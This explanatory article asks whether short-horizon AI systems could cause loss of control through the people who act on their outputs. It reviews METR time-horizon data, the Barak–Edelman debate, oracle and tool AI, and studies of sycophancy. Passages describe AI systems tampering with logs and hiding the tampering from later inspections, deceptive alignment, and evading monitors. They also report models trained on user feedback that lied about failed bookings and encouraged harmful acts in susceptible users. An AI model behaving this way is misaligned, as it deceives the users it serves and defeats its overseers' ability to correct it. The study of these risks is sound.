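# Loss of control through people acting on the outputs of short-horizon AI systems

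## Short-horizon systems and the meaning of loss of control

In research on AI risk, loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, or the processes that run on them, and cannot easily regain that ability. Most accounts of how this might happen involve a very capable system that pursues its own plan over weeks or years. People also act on the outputs of chatbots that answer one question and keep nothing of the exchange. They run the code, send the letter, spend the money, and come back the next day with the results. Such a chatbot seems an unlikely cause of loss of control, but these actions raise the question of whether a system that handles only short tasks could still bring it about if people do the rest.

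Some researchers think short-horizon systems can't cause loss of control. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, for example, rest much of their case against AI takeover on the claim that it would require long-term planning. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about terms, since writers use both "short-horizon" and "loss of control" to mean different things.

### Three meanings of "short-horizon"

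In the first sense, a system is short-horizon if it can reliably complete only tasks that would take a person a short time. The standard example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It managed software tasks that would take a skilled person about four minutes, according to figures that the journalist Timothy B. Lee collected in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that AI agents, meaning systems that use tools and take actions, had more trouble stringing many steps together than performing any one of them, so missing knowledge was not the main obstacle for early short-horizon systems.

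The second meaning concerns how people use the system. A language model is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Within a conversation, it works from its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, accepts a million tokens according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), enough for several long novels. Even with a window that large, the next conversation starts without the earlier material unless the product or the user supplies it again. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from a book on the AI industry, compares this to a consultant whom a client can hire only once. Each new consultant can read the notes of the previous ones and does a finite amount of work before being replaced.

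The third meaning concerns training. Myopic training rewards each response only for its immediate result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment that illustrates this. Feedback on individual answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but not better at producing correct answers.

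A system can be short-horizon in one of these respects but not in others. Fable 5.2 can work through a long programming job, but it can also spend five minutes on a question about a rash and retain nothing. Anyone who argues that AI is harmless because it is "short-horizon" therefore has to specify which property the argument relies on. Only the first of the three has a widely used measure.

### How long a task AI systems can complete

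That measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful ones take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half. If *h* is that length, *t* is the human time for some task and *b* sets how steeply performance falls off, the fitted chance of success is

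p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is rather than how long the AI runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and that a "two-hour task" is one that would take a newcomer to the project two hours, though an experienced insider may need much less. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

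In Lee's summary, the horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, about three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The uncertainty also grew, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at roughly sixteen hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above that level. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* puts the last reading at 17 hours, after which "the benchmark ran out". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the metric, had reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have been growing faster from 2024.

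In November 2026, METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents these results, and its full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, puts the doubling time at four months and describes continued exponential gains on some capabilities, with weaker results on tasks that call for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Other time-horizon estimates of 30 to 40 hours for the best models of late 2026 are extrapolated from a general capability index rather than measured on timed tasks.

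The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are weakest for long tasks, because METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest in its revised set. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) found another distortion: for AI systems, difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

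The choice of 50% matters more. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a system which fails half the time is not reliable, and that success at software implies little about anything else. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the horizon of Mythos Preview at about four hours for 80% success. Using sixteen hours and four hours in the formula above gives *b* = 1 and a 95% horizon of about 50 minutes. Both inputs are shaky, and METR does not publish a 95% figure, but the estimate gives a sense of how much the horizon shrinks when failure would be serious enough to require high reliability.

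Agents do even worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed, on their own, 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the agents' favour for ambiguous or unsolvable requests, 16 minutes at OpenAI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the everyday tasks of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

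Even on this evidence, frontier systems are no longer short-horizon in ability, because they can finish nearly half of a research laboratory's two-to-four-hour tasks without help. However, people can still safely leave a system's work unchecked only when the task is short.

### Why short horizons still matter

Whether short-horizon systems could cause loss of control through people who act on their outputs still matters for three reasons, even if the best systems can already work alone for long stretches. The most obvious reason is that most people do not use AI as an autonomous agent. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, and most of them probably still type a few questions into a chat window. One Useful Thing describes a move from chatting to delegating whole jobs, but it describes the experience of a heavy professional user. Whatever a model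 could do with sixteen hours of work, it influences ordinary users through short exchanges.

Cheaper models also lag behind the frontier. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports a test in which the technology outlet VentureBeat planted five kinds of error in a real program of about 8,400 lines and gave each model three attempts at each kind. Fable 5.2 passed 10 of the 15 attempts for about $89, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 4 for about $1. All four models in the test repaired the simple error every time, and their results differed only on errors whose visible symptom was far from the cause. The test is small, but the pattern fits Fithian's curve, in which weak models can handle short jobs but do worse on long ones. Such models are also widely available. By One Useful Thing's count, 180 models now surpass GPT-4 as it was at release, and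 19 of those can run on a smartphone.

Safety assessments also use horizon length to help judge whether a system could pose a risk of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reason that loss of control would probably require systems to operate autonomously over extended periods, and they cite agents' failure on longer tasks as one reason to judge that current systems lack the necessary capabilities. METR, whose *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its GPT-5 evaluation as progress in assessing the risk of catastrophic loss of control, tends to prioritize models whose evaluation will inform judgments about autonomy. Relying on horizon length in this way has two problems. First, Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025, and the horizon has risen several-fold since GPT-5. Second, and more fundamentally, horizon length measures what a system can do alone,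 so a short horizon does not show what the same system can do with a willing person's help.

### What counts as loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control scenarios as those in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The second condition excludes many cases, such as a system that misbehaves until an engineer switches it off.

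They then distinguish two forms. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for example by deceiving their overseers or disabling a monitor. In passive loss of control, people give up control by adopting AI so widely, and relying on it so heavily for decisions, that they can no longer do without it. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the active form. The definition at the start of this section includes both forms because it covers the processes that run on AI systems as well as the systems themselves.

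Suppose a town's water utility consults a chatbot. If the chatbot gives the operators false readings so that they won't shut it off, and they cannot regain control of the plant, this is active loss of control. If the operators follow its recommendations for ten years, until nobody on the staff can run the plant without it, this is passive loss of control. If a saboteur asks the chatbot how to poison the water supply, this is misuse, because a human has the harmful aim and remains in charge of pursuing it. If the chatbot recommends the wrong chlorine dose, an operator applies it, and a colleague notices the smell and corrects the dose, the utility has had an ordinary accident. The last two cases may do more harm than the first two, but they are not loss of control, because someone is still in control or can regain it.

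Loss of control through people acting on a chatbot's outputs is neither clearly active nor clearly passive. Bengio and colleagues list persuasion and the capacity to delegate tasks among the capabilities relevant to the active form, and they count personalised conversation through a chatbot among the channels by which a system can affect the world. But a case in which a user follows advice that no one designed to mislead is closer to the passive form.

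*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, an AI system can cause people to lose control through disruption alone, without gaining control of anything itself, and it can do so with far less than superhuman intelligence. The paper places this view alongside work on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step.

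A definition this broad covers too much. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has been possible for a long time, and a firm that ruins itself by trusting a bad spreadsheet would presumably count. To exclude such cases, the definition has to rely on its requirement that control be very hard to regain. But their account, unlike the narrower one, distinguishes whose control is lost and at what level. A man whom a chatbot has persuaded to give up his job and his medication may have lost control of his own life, while his family, his doctors and his government have lost no comparable control. Short conversations produce loss of control in the serious sense only if their effects spread beyond the individual to these other levels.

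### What a long project needs

A project that outlasts a single conversation needs *memory*, a record of what has happened so far, and *direction*, something that keeps the aim steady and decides what to do next. A stateless chatbot has neither after the conversation ends, but its user can provide both by saving the transcript, pasting it into the next conversation, and pursuing the same aim for months. The direction may originally have come from the chatbot, the user, or the two together.

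The project needs *action* in the world, and this is where a text generator's limits are most obvious. Bengio and colleagues note that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. A person with a passport and a bank card can pass such a check in minutes. People can also provide physical labour and money, and some can provide authority, as when an official signs a document that a chatbot drafted.

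*Scale* is harder for one person to reach, because someone acting alone on a model's outputs rarely threatens more than a household. Many people could reach it together, even without knowing of one another, if they consult the same model and its outputs push them in the same direction.

The last need is *freedom from correction*, because somebody will usually try to stop a project that is going wrong. A chatbot cannot prevent its developer from changing or withdrawing it, but people can obstruct the developer. Bengio and colleagues expect that some users, as they become more emotionally attached to AI systems, may seek to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. An organisation that can no longer work without a system also protects it, even without emotional attachment.

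People could supply each of these things, but it does not follow that they would supply all of them at once, for the same project, for long enough to matter. Bengio and colleagues say that, for machines, the relevant capabilities would likewise have to work in combination, in sequence and over extended periods outside the laboratory.

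## The dispute over whether loss of control needs long-range planning

Researchers disagree about whether an AI system would have to plan over the long term before people could lose control. *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) argues in detail that it would. Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science. But they doubt that this would let AI systems take power, because takeover requires long-range strategy, and they think superior intelligence adds little there.

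### Barak and Edelman's argument

Barak and Edelman sort AI systems by their goals. They say an agent has a goal if pursuing that goal is, in hindsight, the simplest explanation of what it did. Pursuing a short-term goal produces something people can judge on its merits, such as a bridge design or a stock portfolio chosen to do well next week. A long-term goal, such as raising a country's output over a generation, requires planning over long periods while accounting for many other agents. "Short-horizon" can therefore describe a system's goals, as well as its ability, use or training. A system that finishes a sixteen-hour programming job still has a short-term goal by their definition, so the growth in the time horizons METR measures is not by itself evidence against their view.

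They define loss of control as AI systems with long-term goals of their own becoming powerful enough to destroy much or all of humanity. They think this requires two hypotheses to be true. The first is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. The second, which is much stronger, is that in several key domains *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. They include the second because a hostile AI would have to beat people equipped with every short-term AI tool then available. They grant for the sake of argument that someone could build a successful long-term AI, and make six claims against the second hypothesis.

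Their central claim is that the returns to intelligence diminish as the planning horizon grows. Elaborate weather models beat rules of thumb over a few days, but their advantage shrinks as forecasts reach further ahead, until no method does better than a simple average. If business and politics are similarly chaotic, a far more intelligent strategist would have a large advantage over weeks but little over decades. As evidence, they cite the Swedish army's entrance tests. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored 6.7 on average, compared with 7.4 for future doctors, although the executives earned three times as much.

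The Swedish figures are weak support. In the same data, the average score rises with company size, from 5.8 for the heads of the smallest firms to 6.7 for the heads of the largest. Any job that demands several talents also tends to go to people who are not extreme in any one of them. A commenter objected to the chaos argument on the grounds that wealth and technology keep accumulating, so resources gained today remain useful decades later even if nobody can predict the details. Barak answered that simple rules already capture the predictable part of such trends and the rest is noise.

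The other five claims concern how developers build AI. Developers might extract short-term components from a long-term system without losing much power, and a complex system could explain its reasoning to a simple checker, since checking an answer is easier than finding it. Limits on data and computing power may stop a system from improving itself indefinitely. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, also gets harder as the reward moves further away. If each step has a probability *q* of leading to a dead end, the chance that a run of *H* steps reaches its reward is

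(1 − q)^H.

If the chance of failure at each step, *q*, is 5%, about 60% of ten-step runs succeed, but only 0.6% of hundred-step runs do. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to keep training powerful systems on short-term objectives such as predicting the next word.

Finally, they argue that such training gives a system no reason to acquire long-term goals. Suppose an AI that writes code also writes the tests that will grade its later work. It could write a faulty test, accept a low score for that task, and collect high scores from then on. But its training rewarded each task separately, so it never learned to accept a lower score on one task for higher scores later.

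Barak and Edelman illustrate the result with two companies. In one, human leaders consult an AI adviser, which suggests decisions and explains how each would improve something they can measure, such as market share. In the other, an AI chief executive follows a strategy that nobody can explain briefly and that succeeds only if the company sticks to it, so the board has to trust the system blindly. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work, and doubt that a sensible board would accept one. They conclude that people with short-term AI could compete successfully with a long-term AI.

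This conclusion depends on the human leaders continuing to judge the advice they receive, which Barak and Edelman mostly take for granted. They spend only a few lines dismissing the idea that AI could excel at social manipulation, remarking that intelligence is little help in persuading a dog to give up a bone. Commenters replied that a person is much better at this than another dog, for example by offering something the dog wants more, and that a dog cannot follow an argument. People can follow arguments, which makes them easier to persuade in at least one respect.

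The argument also assumes a contest between two sides. Unpredictability hinders a schemer who needs a long-range plan to succeed, but it does not protect against passive loss of control, which can happen without anyone having foreseen it.

### Christiano's two replies

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Barak and Edelman had considered only the possibility that long-term AI comes to dominate because developers want its skill at planning. He described two other ways it could happen, in which developers end up with AI that has long-term goals without wanting it to.

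The first starts with a business that trains an AI to write code. The business can grade the code by reading it and asking for explanations, or by running it and seeing what happens. Running it usually gives better feedback, especially once the AI's decisions become too hard for people to evaluate. But it also rewards the AI for editing logs, faking user reports or manipulating users, because these make the results look good.

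Later the business discovers some of this tampering and trains the AI against it. The AI may then stop tampering, or it may learn to anticipate later inspections and tamper only in ways that stay hidden for longer. In the second case, the business has given the AI a longer horizon while trying to correct a short-term fault. Each further round of correction can repeat the effect, until the only faults left are those that people never discover or can no longer fix. Christiano put the chance of a significant tampering problem at 40% if developers kept using roughly the techniques of the time, though he called this a wild guess.

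His second mechanism is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to protect a different goal. An AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to score well, since a low score would lead training to change that goal. Many long-term goals therefore produce good scores, while very few short-term goals do. Training on a short-term objective could produce either kind of goal, and behavioural tests would not easily tell them apart. Christiano estimated a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and resist simple fixes. Neither mechanism requires the AI to plan better than people do.

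Edelman, speaking for himself, responded on both tampering and deceptive alignment. On tampering, he asked why businesses would ignore the problem Christiano described, and why an AI would be so good at hiding it. He argued that firms have a motive to act because using a dishonest AI harms them, much as hiring a dishonest employee would. Another commenter thought firms would do something easier, punishing visible misbehaviour until it disappeared without fixing the cause. On deceptive alignment, Edelman agreed that the story was plausible but speculative, and said it would have to happen extremely consistently to establish the stronger hypothesis. Christiano agreed that inconsistency would help, but said people might still be unable to tell which systems were deceiving them.

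Later work gives developers an alternative to the first mechanism. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, developed a training method called MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer rewards each step according to how good its long-run effects seem likely to be, but training optimises each step on its own, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a trick that would raise its reward later. The researchers tested the method in three kinds of simplified environment, including one that represented sensor tampering, and showed that it can prevent multi-step cheating that ordinary reinforcement learning causes, even when the overseer cannot detect the cheating.

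MONA does less to prevent cheating within a single step. David Lindner, one of its developers, told the AI risk podcast AXRP (2025) that an agent can still have an incentive to win approval by bad means within one step. For a chatbot, one step could be a whole answer, and the bad means could include misleading the reader. MONA weakens Christiano's route to long-term goals, but if someone acts on a misleading answer, its effects can extend well beyond that step.

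### When the adviser directs the person

Both of Christiano's mechanisms explain how an AI might come to have long-term goals. Another commenter focused on the human's role and asked how easily a "human with AI advisor" turns into an "AI with a human peripheral", meaning a person who carries out what the AI sends, as a printer does for a computer. The two arrangements might look the same to an outsider, because in both a person asks, an AI answers and the person acts. They differ in whether the person would notice bad advice and refuse to follow it.

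One reply was that people trust a human-led team more than an AI acting alone, which gives the team an advantage wherever success depends on winning allies. Barak similarly argued that people keep AI systems out of positions of power by default, and would want an AI leader to be vastly better than a human one. But if people trust other people more, an AI gains by working through a person. A critic of the essay suggested that an AI could use a human front, and that plenty of people would volunteer if the role brought them money and status in the short term.

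A further thought experiment separates the ability to plan from the wish to see a plan succeed. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, and asks an AI for a plan. The AI cares only about the reward this person gives for its current answer. The person carries out the first steps, reports what happened, and asks what to do next. Together they might reach a goal that the person could not reach alone, even though the AI never cared about next year. The person supplies the long-term goal, and the AI supplies at least some of the foresight.

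Whether short-term systems can have that much foresight is an open question. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* outlines one way to get it from a model that optimizes only for near-term results. For a question that resolves in ten years, a developer could ask the model each year to predict its own forecast a year later, then reward it for how closely the two match. Only the last forecast would be scored against the real outcome. This method has not been demonstrated, and it requires the developer to repeat the question for ten years. If the subject is chaotic enough, the forecasts will be no better than a rule of thumb.

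### Oracles and tools

Barak and Edelman compare their distinction to an older one between "tool AI" and "agent AI", although their short-term AI also includes systems that drive cars or trade shares. The older debate dealt more directly with how an AI's answers can affect the world through the people who read them.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), examined the oracle AI, a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. One danger is that a very intelligent oracle could manipulate its questioners through its answers. Locking the machine in a sealed room does not prevent this, because an oracle is useless unless people read its answers and act on them.

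Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. A tool AI would calculate which action best serves some purpose and summarise the calculation and the alternatives, whereas an agent would also carry out the action. Karnofsky's tool has no wants, so it has no reason to slant its answer to influence what the user does. It can still mislead the user by mistake, as when a map application gives a bad route.

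Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would favor agents over tools. A system that acts by itself is faster and cheaper than one that waits for a person, so users have a reason to let it act. He added that agents would also become more intelligent, because they can act to choose what to learn from and what to compute next. If Gwern is right about the economics, there is likely to be an intermediate stage in which a person approves every answer without reading it closely. The system would then still formally be a tool, but the person would no longer provide the check that Karnofsky's proposal relies on.

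Armstrong and his co-authors worry about an oracle that has aims regarding its reader, while Karnofsky assumes a system without such aims. Gwern's argument works in either case, because the pressure he describes comes from users who want to save time.

### Planning in recent threat models

Most recent accounts of loss of control still assume that the AI system itself does the planning. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews published threat models and draws eight properties from them, including agency, persuasion, self-preservation and strategic deception. Agency, which covers making and carrying out plans, is central to every threat model the paper identifies, and the paper calls autonomy a necessary condition for loss of control.

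Planning matters more in some of the threat models than in others. In the review's account, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith focuses on systems that combine advanced capabilities, agentic planning and awareness of how power works, so planning is part of what makes them dangerous. A 2025 paper led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio instead lists long-term planning among several capabilities that could make a misaligned system *more* dangerous.

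The agreement on agency partly reflects which scenarios the reviewers chose. Uuk and colleagues considered only AI that seeks power and resists correction, because they think it is the hardest case to recover from. They left out passive loss of control and cases where people delegate decisions to AI, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Across 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025, they judged both agency and persuasion "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports them but has significant flaws. They rated the evidence for each property separately and did not model how the properties combine, so the ratings don't establish whether strong persuasion could make up for weak agency.

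Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, do combine such properties. They score a model on misaligned motive (*M*), harm-enabling capability (*C*) and monitoring evasion (*E*), and multiply the three:

loss-of-control score = M × C × E.

The score is zero if any factor is zero. But *C* has three parts: autonomy, which they define as sustained goal-directed action without human intervention, skill at cyberattacks, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the three parts count equally, a model that scores 0 for autonomy and 0.6 for each of the others has a capability score of 0.4. A lack of autonomy therefore lowers the estimated risk without removing it. Persuasion appears under *E*, as a way to get past a monitor, and sycophancy appears under *M*.

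Across 13 models, the score correlated at 0.84 with failure rates in 400 simulated cases. In these simulations, the models pursued harmful objectives autonomously, and another AI model, GPT-4.1, acted as the monitor. The result is evidence that the score predicts what models do by themselves. Huang and colleagues did not test a model that lacks autonomy but has a cooperative user.

One reply to Carlsmith holds that a human operator can supply the planning and strategic awareness while the AI provides the advanced capability. The operator sets out the steps, makes the critical decisions and hides the operation. The reply cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States developed to sabotage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, as a precedent because people did all the planning. It also concedes that one person can direct only a limited number of systems, and that people and machines working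 together leave traces that investigators can find.

Stuxnet shows that people can do the planning for a harmful project, but its creators were pursuing their own aim, which makes it a case of misuse. It does not show whether people would do the planning for a course of action that they did not choose and would reject if they understood it.

### What would have to be true

The dispute is over whether AI systems that have no long-term goals and cannot carry out long plans could still cause loss of control because people keep the process going. Several things would have to be true for this to happen, and evidence could count against each of them.

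- **Short answers add up.** A series of them has to lead people somewhere they would not otherwise have gone. This could happen through a plan made one step at a time, or without any plan, if many answers lean the same way. It would count against the claim if people who consult AI ended up pursuing the same aims, in much the same way, as people who don't.
- **People stop judging the advice.** Barak and Edelman's adviser is safe only while someone compares its suggestions with results they understand. If users given bad advice usually noticed and refused it, including on questions they could not answer themselves, the human-led team would be as robust as they expect.
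- **The harmful aim does not come from the user.** Otherwise the case is misuse. Records showing that users in the worst cases had already settled on their course before they consulted a chatbot would weaken the claim considerably.
- **The effects spread beyond individuals.** If the answers pushed different people in different directions, much of their influence would cancel out at the level of a company or a country.
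- **Correction fails.** The claim would be in trouble if relatives, colleagues or regulators regularly caught such processes early and reversed them at modest cost. It would be stronger if the AI tools they used for checking shared the faults of the system they were checking, as Christiano feared.

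## How training on short-term approval produces lasting influence

Many short answers can add up to a large influence on people only if they consistently push in the same direction. A user with a fixed aim or an AI system with a long-term goal can cause this consistency. Training can also cause it when neither the user nor the system has such a goal, because developers keep adjusting the model towards answers that users like, and those answers may gradually change what users like.

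Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to send her sister an angry letter. In one answer, the chatbot says her anger makes sense and sharpens the wording. In another, it asks how her sister might see the quarrel. She gives the supportive answer a thumbs-up. The developer uses millions of such ratings to train the next version to produce more answers like those that scored well, so it takes her side more readily. After a few months, a balanced answer may strike her as cold, and she rates it lower than she would have at the start. The developer then trains on her new ratings. Nobody planned for her to fall out with her sister, and each rating concerned a single answer.

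Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when ratings push a model towards agreement. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer uses people's choices between answers to build a reward model, which predicts how much people would like any given answer, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. At the start of this training, the model's tendency to endorse a user's belief rises or falls according to the covariance between endorsement and reward. If the model endorses the belief in a share *p* of its answers, that covariance is

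p(1 − p) × (average reward of endorsing answers − average reward of other answers).

If a model endorses a false belief half the time, a reward model that only slightly favours agreement is enough for training to raise that share. Training has nothing to amplify if the model never endorses the belief. In computational experiments, Shapira and his co-authors found that reward gaps favouring agreement were common and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. They propose an agreement penalty, which lowers the reward for answers that endorse the belief just enough to stop endorsement from rising, while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible.

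### When a short-sighted learner changes its own inputs

In this formula, the raters do not change. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines what happens when they do. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system's own behaviour causes in the data it receives. For example, a news service that tries to predict readers' clicks can become more accurate by learning their tastes or by making their tastes easier to predict. Such a shift can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm leads drivers to avoid the crashes it predicted.

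An incentive to cause such a shift is *hidden* if the system would score better by doing so but its training never teaches it to. The incentive is *revealed* if training does teach it, given enough capacity and experience. Krueger and his co-authors tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
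|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |

Each defection gains the agent half a point in the current round and loses it a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, while one that always defects averages −1/2. The researchers trained agents on the current round's reward alone, so a properly myopic agent should defect, and the agents did so under ordinary training.

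The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents now cooperated. Each agent still learned only from the current round, but those that happened to cooperate tended to be doing better when the agents were compared, so they were copied. Selection therefore favored behavior that helped in later rounds, even though the individual agents weren't learning to plan for them.

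Another learner cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs without any such selection. It used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each move is worth. It usually repeated its last move, so most of its cooperative moves followed cooperation and earned 0, while most of its defections followed defection and earned −1/2. Its estimates therefore favored cooperation, even though the benefit came from the previous move rather than the current one.

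Krueger and his co-authors largely removed the effect by *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to another. Cooperation fell to near the level of ordinary training, although it still reached 20% with some small populations. Swapping did not work in a more elaborate simulation of a news service, where readers grew more interested in the topics the service showed them and left if it did not suit them. There, population-based training made the service accurate sooner and shifted readers' interests faster and further, with or without swapping. Because the researchers built susceptible readers into the simulation, it shows how the choice of algorithm affects the drift but not how susceptible real readers are.

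A chatbot company does something similar to population-based training when it tries out several candidate models and keeps the one that users like and return to. Even if the company trains each candidate on single ratings, return visits depend on how earlier answers affected the user. Swapping users between models would also be hard to arrange, because a user changed by one model usually comes back to that model or its successor.

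### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct test using language models. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The model held conversations of one or two turns with simulated users, played by other language models, which rated each conversation favourably or unfavourably. The researchers trained the model on the most strongly rated conversations and repeated the process until user satisfaction stopped rising.

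Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed with an error the user could not see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, simulated users of a therapy chatbot wanted to take drugs or commit violence and rewarded the model for supporting them, and it learned to encourage them.

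Few real people would reward a therapist for that, so Williams and his co-authors reduced the share of susceptible users to 2%. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while responding properly to the other 98%. It identified the susceptible users from background details in the conversation, such as hints that someone was gullible or over-dependent, and the result held even when those hints did not mention gullibility. Susceptible users preferred encouragement to candour and the rest did not, so the model could please both groups only by treating them differently.

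This targeting also made the harm hard to find. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but the booking assistant stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

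The main weakness of the study is that the researchers invented the susceptible users. It shows what training does when ratings reward harm, but not how many real people give such ratings or how reliably a model could identify them. The results do not seem peculiar to one small model, since Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. They also did not depend on long-range optimisation, since one or two steps were enough to produce them. When the researchers optimised over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase noticeably.

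### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered the problem with real users in spring 2025. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

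OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It released the update on 24 and 25 April. Users soon reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and, according to VentureBeat (2025), supporting "outright delusions and destructive ideas". On 27 April OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

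The update contradicted OpenAI's stated aims. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. But the new training signal rewarded popularity, and OpenAI's trial with users measured popularity too.

The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that users' ratings can help make a widely used model more sycophantic, although OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It does not show the whole loop, because the update lasted only days, too little time for users to change and for their new ratings to shape another model. It also counts against the idea that correction fails, because the public noticed the fault and the company reversed it within a week. But the change was abrupt enough for people to notice. If the same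 shift had arrived in small steps over a year, users would have had no recent, less sycophantic version to compare it with, and some might have objected to its removal, as users did when they later campaigned to keep GPT-4o.

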